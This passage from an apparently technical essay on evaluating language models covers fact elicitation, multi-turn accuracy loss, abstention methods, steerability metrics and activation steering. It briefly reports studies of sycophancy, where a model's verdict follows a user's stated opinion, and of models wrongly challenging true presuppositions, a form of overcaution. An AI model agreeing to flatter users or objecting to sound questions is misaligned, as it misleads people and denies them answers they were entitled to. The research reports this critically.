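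Errors accumulate in this way with or without a preliminary round, so the round helps only if it makes the facts more reliable or easier to combine. Let *r* be the chance that the first reply is true, *a* the chance of a right answer after a true reply, *b* the chance after a false one, and *c* the chance with no preliminary round. Elicitation helps if

*r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *b* > *c*

In the example with two facts, *r* and *a* are both 0.8 and *b* is close to zero, so the left side is about 0.64. If the model already gets 64% of these questions right without preparation, elicitation does not improve its accuracy.

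This could explain why the preliminary round in the 2023 study greatly improved answers to numeric questions but not to multi-hop ones. For a numeric question, the first reply can list the things to be counted, but the key nouns in a multi-hop question cover only the start of the chain. A round about *Alien* can supply the director's name, but the user has no reason to ask about Ridley Scott because the question doesn't name him. Tan and colleagues did not test this explanation, but a tester could add a round about the person named in the first reply, which should improve multi-hop answers if the explanation is right.

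### Where elicitation and decomposition came from

Researchers had tried both methods before the 2023 study. *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning* (Liu et al., 2021) describes a form of elicitation. A model wrote several statements related to a question, and the researchers added them to the question before asking for an answer. This achieved the best results at the time on three sets of commonsense questions, including one on numerical facts, such as how many wings a penguin has.

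*Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (Press et al., 2022) introduced self-ask prompting, in which the model writes follow-up questions and answers them before giving its final answer, all in a single reply. On 125 two-step questions, a version of GPT-3 scored 57.6% with self-ask and 46.4% with ordinary chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting, a difference of 14 questions.

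*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou et al., 2022) presented a method in which the model splits a problem into easier ones and solves them in order, with each answer added to the next prompt. On a task that turns commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions, the method scored at least 99%, compared with 16% for chain-of-thought prompting. The task suits the method unusually well, because the parts of a command are easy to separate and the model needs no outside facts.

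### Revealing a question piece by piece

Models usually give worse answers when they receive a question in pieces over several turns. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split 600 instructions into pieces and tested 15 models on them. The tasks were writing code, database queries and commands for other software, solving arithmetic problems, describing tables, and summarising documents.

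In one arithmetic problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to have 60. The researchers split it into five pieces:

- How long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
- The fight is with his sister.
- He can make 20 snowballs an hour.
- He wants 60 in total.
- Two melt every 15 minutes.

After the fourth piece, the obvious answer is three hours. The last piece changes the answer to five, because eight snowballs melt for every 20 made in an hour.

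A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The conversation ended when the tested model answered correctly or the pieces ran out, so a model could make several attempts. As a control, the researchers also gave all the pieces in one message, which keeps the changed wording but removes the separate turns. The table shows accuracy on the arithmetic problems for seven of the models.

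| Model | Original problem | All pieces in one message | One piece at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 92.9% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4o | 93.8% | 91.9% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.7% | 89.7% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.2% | 89.3% | 64.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85.4% | 87.2% | 70.0% |
| o3 | 81.6% | 80.0% | 63.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9% | 62.6% | 37.4% |

Across all tasks, models kept 95.1% of their original performance when they received the pieces together, so rewording explains little of the loss. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did about as badly as the others.

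Laban and Hayashi report that overall average performance fell from 90% to 65%. The 90% can't be a plain average over all six tasks, because no model scored above 55% on describing tables or 32% on summaries, even with the full instruction. Their other overall figure, an average relative loss of 39%, matches the detailed results.

They also separated a loss of ability from a loss of consistency. Each model attempted each task ten times. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of a task's ten scores, and unreliability is the difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles, both averaged over all tasks. For example, a model that always solves six tasks out of ten and never solves the other four has an aptitude of 60% and no unreliability. A model that solves nine of the ten tasks about two times in three, and never solves the tenth, also averages about 60%, but its aptitude is 90% and its unreliability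 is 90 points.

With piecemeal questioning, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. Laban and Hayashi conclude that models mostly become less reliable rather than less able. But the way aptitude is measured makes that conclusion more likely. If percentiles are calculated in the usual way, a model that succeeds in only two of its ten attempts at a right-or-wrong task still gets full marks for aptitude. A fall from ten successes to two would therefore count entirely as lost reliability.

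One likely cause is that models answer too early and then rely on what they wrote. On code and arithmetic, models averaged 30.9% when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4% when they first attempted one in the last fifth. This is only a correlation, since the researchers did not control when models answered. Huang and colleagues found more direct evidence when they removed the models' earlier replies from split arithmetic problems and accuracy partly recovered.

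*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) offers a different explanation from early answers. It attributes the loss mainly to a gap between what users express and what models take them to mean. The simulated users in the original study did not correct a model's wrong assumptions, though a real user might. Rewriting users' input to make their intention clearer recovered much of the lost performance.

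Newer models still have difficulty when a request develops over several messages. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) used a simulated user who also revised details and changed the task, which makes the test harder than splitting a fixed question across messages. DeepSeek V3.2 lost roughly 30% of its single-turn accuracy on a set of database questions, and GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 did worse as the changes became more complex.

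### Does this count against asking for facts first?

The results for piecemeal questioning don't count against elicitation. "Tell me about the film *Alien*" is a complete request that the model can answer without guessing what the user will say next, and the user then asks the full question in one message. Spreading a task over several turns isn't always harmful either. Laban and Hayashi found no clear loss when GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini translated a document two sentences at a time, a task in which each new part was complete enough to translate by itself.

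Another experiment in the same paper is closer to elicitation, and its result is less reassuring. After a conversation that gave the task piece by piece, the researchers added a final message repeating all the pieces. On the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers, this raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1% to 76.6%, but the model scored 90.9% when it received the same pieces in a single message with no earlier conversation. A complete final question doesn't fully cancel the effect of earlier bad replies. In elicitation, the earlier reply should contain facts rather than a premature answer, but false facts could do similar damage.

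Handa and Azad tested piecemeal questioning on multi-hop questions, which are closer to those in the 2023 study. Asking piecemeal lowered the ten models' average F1 score from 23.0 to 19.0 when they had no access to documents. Rewording the question as a list of clues accounted for 2.5 of those four points, and spreading the clues over several messages accounted for only 1.5. The loss was 3.9 points for questions requiring two facts, 1.7 for three and 2.9 for four, so it did not grow steadily with the number of facts.

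Splitting a question across separate turns may lower scores by more than 1.5 points, because Handa and Azad counted the best answer in each conversation, and a model gets several attempts when there are several messages. They also tested models that could search a set of documents. Even when the search found every passage needed to answer the question, the models scored 11.6 points lower when they got the question in pieces than when they got it in full, so models don't always combine the facts they have in the conversation.

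### Listing the information needed

Chain-of-Self-Questioning, which Şenol (2026) describes in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, is a form of elicitation that lets the model decline to answer. The model first lists the information it would need to answer the question. For each item, it states the fact it would rely on and its confidence in that fact, from 0 to 100. In the main version, the software averages these figures:

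*s̄* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₘ) / *m*

Here *m* is the number of items and each *s* is a confidence between 0 and 1. If the average is at least 0.90, the model receives the accepted facts and answers the question. Otherwise the software records "I don't know".

An average can hide the model's uncertainty about one fact. If the model is 100% confident that Ridley Scott directed *Alien* but only 80% confident about his birthplace, the average is 90% and the model may answer. But the answer depends on both facts, so it can't be more reliable than the less certain one. Şenol also tested a version that counts only essential facts and another that sets a minimum confidence for each essential fact. Both gave results similar to the main version's.

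The main experiment used 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and 11 models. The table shows the averages.

| | CoT baseline | Chain-of-Self-Questioning |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, out of all questions | 13.1% | 8.9% |
| Questions not answered | 0% | 12.3% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 86.9% | 89.7% |
| Right answers, out of all questions | 86.9% | about 79% |

The method gave fewer wrong answers in all 11 models, but it also gave fewer right ones. Of the questions it declined, the baseline had answered about 69% correctly and about 31% incorrectly. This was still better than declining at random, because the baseline got only 13.1% of all questions wrong. Declining the same number of questions at random would have lowered the share of wrong answers only to about 11.5%.

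When models listed facts first, nearly all the benefit came from declining to answer. On average, a model gave about 34 fewer wrong answers than the baseline, and it declined about 31 of the questions the baseline had answered wrongly. Among the questions it did answer, the net improvement was only about three answers out of 700.

The baseline was also weak. It could not decline a question, and its "CoT" prompt told the model to think silently and reply with only a label, so an ordinary model could not write any steps. A fairer baseline would have let the model reason in writing and answer "I don't know". The results also need repeating, because eight of the 11 models, from Mistral 7B to Claude 5 Sonnet, scored between 89.0% and 89.2% when asked to answer directly. Models of such different ability would not normally score so similarly.

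A smaller experiment used 300 factual questions with free-text answers and five models, and this time the baseline wrote out its reasoning. The method declined to answer 17% of the questions. Wrong answers fell from 41.2% to 27.4% of all questions, and right answers fell from 58.8% to about 56%. Accuracy on answered questions rose from 58.8% to 67.0%. The method seems more useful on these harder questions, but the baseline still could not decline.

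### Controls for a fair test

To find out whether a preliminary round improves answers, and why, a tester should compare it with other conditions besides asking the question alone. The table describes these comparisons for the question about *Alien*.

| Condition | What comes before the answer |
|---|---|
| Question only | The full question |
| Elicitation | A request for facts about *Alien*, the model's reply, then the full question |
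| Same text in one turn | A single message containing those facts and the full question |
| Irrelevant first round | A request for facts about a river, a reply of similar length, then the full question |
| Equal number of tokens | The full question, then as much written reasoning as elicitation produced |

If the same text works equally well in one turn, the facts help but the separate rounds don't. Comparing the results with those from the irrelevant round shows whether the facts matter.

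The last condition is necessary because elicitation lets the model write more before it answers. If ordinary reasoning of the same length improves the score as much, the user doesn't need a separate round. For a reasoning model, that length should include the reasoning trace. This control is especially important for Chain-of-Self-Questioning, which uses at least three stages while the baselines use one.

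A tester can also change the fact in the first reply and state beforehand how the answer should change. If "directed by Ridley Scott" becomes "directed by James Cameron", a model that relies on the first reply should answer "Kapuskasing" instead of "South Shields". If it still answers "South Shields", it probably didn't need the first round for that question.

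## What passing these tests says about controllability

Researchers have measured controllability in at least three ways, which can give different results for the same reply. For example, a user might ask a model to cut a friendly 400-word letter to 200 words.

- Tan and colleagues call a model controllable if its outputs meet people's expectations after a change to the input. If the expectation is a shorter letter, a 300-word version passes.
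- Benchmarks such as IFEval check whether the output satisfies a stated constraint. The 300-word version now fails, but a 200-word version passes even if the friendly letter has become a cold one.
- Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measure how far the output lands from where the user wanted it, including changes the user did not ask for. The cold letter loses marks for its tone. They call this property steerability.

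Most of the tests in the earlier sections measure controllability in the first or second way. The third requires more from the tester, who has to specify a target for the output and measure properties that should stay the same.

### Measuring where the output lands

Chang and colleagues treat each text as a point whose coordinates are scores from 0 to 1 for properties such as reading difficulty and formality. Let *z*₀ be the source text, *z*∗ the user's goal and *z* the model's rewrite. The steering error is the distance between the goal and the rewrite:

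steering error = ‖*z*∗ − *z*‖

They then split the error in two. If *a* is the part of *z*∗ − *z* that lies along the line from the source to the goal, and *b* is the part at right angles to that line, then

miscalibration = |*a*| / ‖*z*∗ − *z*₀‖

orthogonality = |*b*| / ‖*z* − *z*₀‖

Miscalibration compares the error in the requested direction with the amount of change the user requested. Orthogonality compares the unrequested change with the total distance the text moved, so it measures side effects.

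For example, a user wants a text to be harder to read but no more formal. With reading difficulty as the first coordinate and formality as the second, the source is (0.3, 0.5), the goal is (0.6, 0.5) and the rewrite lands at (0.5, 0.7). The text became harder to read, so it passes a directional expectation test (DIR). But the other measures show two faults:

steering error = √(0.1² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.22

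miscalibration = 0.1 / 0.3 ≈ 0.33

orthogonality = 0.2 / √(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.71

The rewrite fell a third short of the requested change, and its formality rose by as much as its reading difficulty.

Orthogonality is the sine of the angle between the requested movement and the actual one, which is 45° here, so it depends on the movement's direction, not its size. A rewrite at (0.31, 0.51) would also score 0.71, although its formality has hardly changed. A model that returns the text untouched gets a perfect orthogonality score because it has caused no side effects, even though it hasn't made the requested change. Orthogonality is therefore hard to interpret without the steering error.

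### Results on 2,048 rewriting requests

Chang and colleagues took 64 texts from news sites, Reddit, novels and television recaps, and set 32 goals for each. They measured reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length with fixed formulas. Each request named three of these properties, for example asking the model to make the text longer, more formal and less varied in its vocabulary. They used "slightly" to request small changes and "much" to request large ones. In the main comparison, they also told the model to change nothing else, even if the result sounded awkward. Before scoring, they grouped the changes into the same size bands as the prompt, so that a model would not lose marks for not guessing an exact amount.

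The median steering error was 0.452 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.429 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.770 for choosing a random level of each property. But the random baseline is easy to beat, since even a model that returned every text unchanged would probably score about 0.65 to 0.7, based on a rough calculation from the size of the requested changes. The two models' errors were only about a third lower than that estimate.

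Side effects were large. Llama 3.3 70B had a median orthogonality of 0.718, which corresponds to a text moving at about 46° to the requested direction. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change, but their side effects were not much smaller. Miscalibration fell from 0.667 for the 8B version of Llama 3.1 to 0.455 for the 70B version.

Some properties tended to change together. When Llama 3.3 70B was asked to make a text harder to read, it often made it more formal as well. Its median error was 0.404 on requests to move reading difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 on requests to move them in opposite directions.

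Changing the prompt did little to reduce side effects. The researchers tried eight kinds of prompt on Llama 3.1 8B, including a chain-of-thought prompt in which the model had to propose and discuss its edits before rewriting the text. Adding specific editing advice and dropping the ban on other changes reduced miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, but orthogonality, which measures side effects, stayed high with every prompt.

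Repeated sampling worked better. When the researchers let Llama 3.1 8B try four times and kept the rewrite with the lowest steering error, the median error fell to 0.404, lower than any model achieved in one attempt. Each further doubling of the number of attempts lowered the error by at most 0.031. The model could evidently produce better rewrites than it usually did. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction between what a model can produce and what a user with a particular goal can get from it. But repeated sampling requires someone to measure every attempt against the goal, which ordinary users can't easily do.

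Finally, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning (RL). Each training request asked for a change in either reading difficulty or formality. The table gives averages over 1,024 new requests.

| Version of the model | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
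| Trained to reduce steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training on the full steering error reduced it by 60%, almost entirely because the model changed the requested property by closer to the right amount. Orthogonality rose slightly, but the comparison is unfair because the untrained model copied the source text unchanged in 135 cases, which kept its orthogonality low. The last two rows show the danger of optimising a single measure, since each version did badly on the measure its training left out.

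Chang and colleagues also report that training almost closed the gap in orthogonality between requests to move the two properties in the same direction and requests to move them in opposite directions. This was mostly because scores on the easier requests worsened from 0.216 to 0.322, while scores on the harder ones barely improved, from 0.330 to 0.317.

The models in these experiments date from 2023 to 2025, so newer ones may do better.

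### Broad requests and exact ones

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, tested whether control depends on how precisely the user specifies the change. Their benchmark, SteerEval, has 72 target behaviours covering language features, sentiment and personality, at three levels of specification:

- Level 1 states what to express, such as enthusiasm.
- Level 2 states how to express it, such as with celebratory emphasis.
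- Level 3 states the exact form, such as the word "hooray".

The researchers compared prompts with activation steering, which changes a model's internal calculations while it writes. Two of their activation methods, PCA and DiffMean, derive the change from statistics of the model's internal activity, and a third, RePS, learns it from pairs of good and bad answers. GPT-4.1 mini rated each reply from 0 to 4 for the target behaviour (*c*), for following the user's instruction (*i*) and for fluency (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

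score = 3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*)

This penalises a serious fault more than an ordinary average would. Ratings of 4, 4 and 1 give a score of 2, although their ordinary average is 3.

The table shows scores averaged over the three areas and three small models from 2024 (Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B), calculated from the published results.

| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
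| No steering | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Prompt | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Prompt with three pairs of examples | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| PCA | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| DiffMean | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| RePS | 2.9 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

Xu and colleagues' conclusion that control often gets worse as requests become more exact holds for activation steering but not for prompting, which worked about equally well at every level of exactness. Stronger steering also tended to produce more of the target behaviour but make the model less fluent and worse at following instructions.

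Prompting looks much better here than in the rewriting experiment, partly because the two studies count different side effects. Chang and colleagues mark a reply down if it becomes longer or more formal than the user wanted, but Xu and colleagues may still give it full marks for fluency. Models in SteerEval are also asked for only one behaviour at a time, so they don't have to balance competing requests.

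### From a passed test to a controllable model

To conclude from passed tests that users can control a model, one has to assume four things:

1. The tester knows which way the output should move.
2. The output moved because of the instruction.
3. The measure captures what the user intends.
4. The tested edits are representative of those users will make.

Failed tests rely on similar assumptions. If the tester expected the wrong change, for example, a failure reveals nothing about the model.

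### Does the tester know the right direction?

Many requests have no single right direction. In one prompt, Chang and colleagues asked only for a "higher-quality" text, which could mean a longer or shorter one. Even a clear request leaves some things open. A user who asks for a more difficult text may also expect it to become more formal, in which case the extra formality is not a side effect.

A tester can choose edits whose effect follows from their meaning, such as swapping the two places in "Is X south of Y?". For open-ended requests, the tester can give users a goal. Vafa and colleagues took an output from a model and asked people to get the model to reproduce it. This gave them a known goal that the model could reach, since it had already produced that output. The text and image models they tested still did poorly. However, the assigned goal may differ from what people would want in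 practice.

### When a model should not do as asked

Sometimes a model's answer should stay the same even when the user clearly favors a particular one. *SWAY* (2026), a study of sycophancy (the tendency to agree with users), uses posts from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Each prompt has one version in which the user is certain the writer is at fault and another in which the user is certain the writer is not. In both, the model must choose one of two verdicts. If the verdict follows the user's opinion, a tester could mistake the change for controllability. But the facts in the post are the same, so the verdict should be too, which calls for an invariance test (INV).

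A model may also be right to refuse the requested answer type. One example is the question "Is Mars's third moon larger than Phobos? Answer yes or no." Mars has only two moons, so "yes" would be false and "no" would suggest that a smaller third moon exists. A good reply points out the mistake, but a program that accepts only "yes" or "no" would mark it as non-compliant.

One objection to allowing such replies is that models may start correcting questions that have nothing wrong with them. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) show that this happens in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, which compares methods for making models detect false presuppositions (false assumptions that a question makes without stating them). Methods that handled false presuppositions better almost always did worse on ordinary questions. The best methods for false presuppositions relied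 on models to check facts, and those models rejected many true statements as well as false ones.

The table shows how often two models judged individual presuppositions correctly. The models were given no extra documents unless stated. Syn-QA² has artificial questions built from a database, and Cancer-Myth has questions about cancer.

| Model and dataset | False ones rejected | True ones accepted |
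|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Syn-QA² | 92.3% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash with web search, Syn-QA² | 93.7% | 76.3% |
| OLMo 3 7B, Syn-QA² | 96.3% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Cancer-Myth | 93.0% | 32.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, Cancer-Myth | 98.0% | 21.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B, Cancer-Myth | 100% | 17.2% |

OLMo's results in the first column are near-perfect mostly because it tends to reject everything. Even Gemini's best result on true presuppositions would mean many wrong challenges in practice. Wang and colleagues classified 100 questions from real conversations with chatbots and found false presuppositions in about 13%. If each question had one presupposition, Gemini with web search would correctly challenge about 12% of all questions and wrongly challenge about 21%.

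The tester can answer the objection by testing both kinds of question together. For example, the question about a third moon can be paired with "Is Mars's other moon larger than Phobos? Answer yes or no." The model should correct the first question and just answer "no" to the second. A model that always obeys or always objects will fail one of the two.

### Did the instruction cause the change?

An output can move in the expected direction for reasons other than the instruction. The change may be due to chance, or the model may have a default style that it uses whenever it rewrites a text. If that style is fairly formal, a request to make casual messages more formal will seem to work even if the model ignores the word "formal".

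In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) asked three small models for stories with a given level of formality, from 0 to 1, and scored the stories with a separate program. If a story missed the target, the next message gave the model the requested and actual scores and said whether the story was too formal or too informal. Without worked examples, all three models leaned towards formal writing, and none could cover the whole range within five turns. A tester who asked only for more formality would not have noticed either problem.

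A tester can address this objection by also asking for the opposite change to the same text. If requests for more and less formality both produce a more formal text, the model's default style is the likely cause. An irrelevant instruction, such as the restaurant remark Kojima and colleagues used, is another control. Requests for an exact word are easier to interpret because models hardly ever use the word unprompted, as the unsteered scores at SteerEval's third level show.

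Even when the instruction causes the change, the result may not match the request closely, so Cheng and colleagues separate controllability from calibration. They call a model controllable over a range if users can reach every value in it from any starting point, or in practice from at least 90% of starting points. Calibration is how closely the resulting value matches the requested one.

With five worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B both covered the full range of formality by the fifth turn, but Qwen3 matched the requested formality more closely. Both models often overshot the target despite the feedback. Without examples, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model missed the requested value by about 0.25 on average, not much better than the 0.33 expected from random values.

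### Does the measure capture the intention?

A formula can fail to measure what a user means. In one case, Chang and colleagues' trained model had to make a text less formal without changing its reading difficulty. It replaced "thrust into the limelight" with "totally getting roasted" and added many filler words. The text became much less formal, but its reading difficulty rose from US grade 9.9 to 12.6.

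The rise follows from the formula, which counts only the length of sentences and words:

grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

The average sentence grew from 23 to 33 words, which added 3.9 grades, while slightly shorter words subtracted about 1.2. But readers would probably not find the slangy version almost three grades harder, so the formula may exaggerate the side effect.

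Chang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B whether the original or the rewrite was harder to read, more formal and so on, and compared its answers with their formulas. Llama and the formulas agreed 84% of the time on length, 73% on reading difficulty, 73% on formality and 67% on variety of vocabulary, where guessing would give about 50%. The agreement is modest, though Llama could be wrong as often as the formulas.

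Formulas have the advantage that anyone can check why a reply received its score. When a language model does the scoring, it is harder to tell whether a bad score reflects a fault in the reply or in the scoring. A tester can use both methods and read the replies on which they disagree.

The tester also has to measure what should stay the same, just as a test of answer types has to measure correctness as well as compliance. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) presents eleven such measures for steering methods, including fluency, whether the reply still addresses the instruction, accuracy on exam questions and social bias. It tests every method on the same examples, so differences between methods don't come from the choice of questions. These measures can still miss side effects that nobody thought to include.

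### Are the tested edits typical?

Tests tend to use simple, separate requests, but users combine requests in unusual ways and add instructions that may conflict. Error was higher when models were asked to change reading difficulty and formality in opposite directions, which shows that results for common combinations can be too optimistic. Neither Chang and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues tested multi-turn conversations.

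It is possible to state how much of a model's range a sample of requests is likely to cover. Cheng and colleagues divide the possible scores into *N* bands and draw *m* random requests from one starting point. To find every band that a share *p* or more of the requests would reach, with a risk of at most δ of missing one, the tester needs

*m* ≥ max(*N*, log(δ/*N*) / log(1 − *p*))

With ten bands and 5% for both *p* and δ, 104 requests are enough. The guarantee holds for any model, but only for the kinds of request and starting point that the tester sampled, so a result for "Write a story with formality 0.3" does not apply to "Make this sound less stuffy".

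A test can support a narrower claim about controllability if the tester says which requests it covers. Chang and colleagues deliberately gave rare goals the same weight as common ones. This helps find weaknesses, but the average error doesn't show how often a typical user will be disappointed. To estimate that, the tester needs to know how common each kind of request is.

Wang and colleagues made this adjustment for false presuppositions. If *F* is a method's average score on questions with a false presupposition and *T* its score on ordinary questions, both from 1 to 5, its expected score in normal use is

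0.13 × *F* + 0.87 × *T*

Suppose one method scores 2 on questions with false presuppositions and 5 on ordinary questions, while another scores 5 and 3. The second method has the higher average on a benchmark with equal numbers of each, 4.0 to 3.5. But the first has the higher average in normal use, 4.61 to 3.26, because only 13% of questions there have false presuppositions. In the experiments, too, simply asking the question gave the best expected score, although it was especially poor at catching false presuppositions.

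The 13% figure comes from only 100 questions, and Wang and colleagues expect a higher share in fields such as medicine and law. In the invented example, the first method does better until 40% of questions contain false presuppositions.
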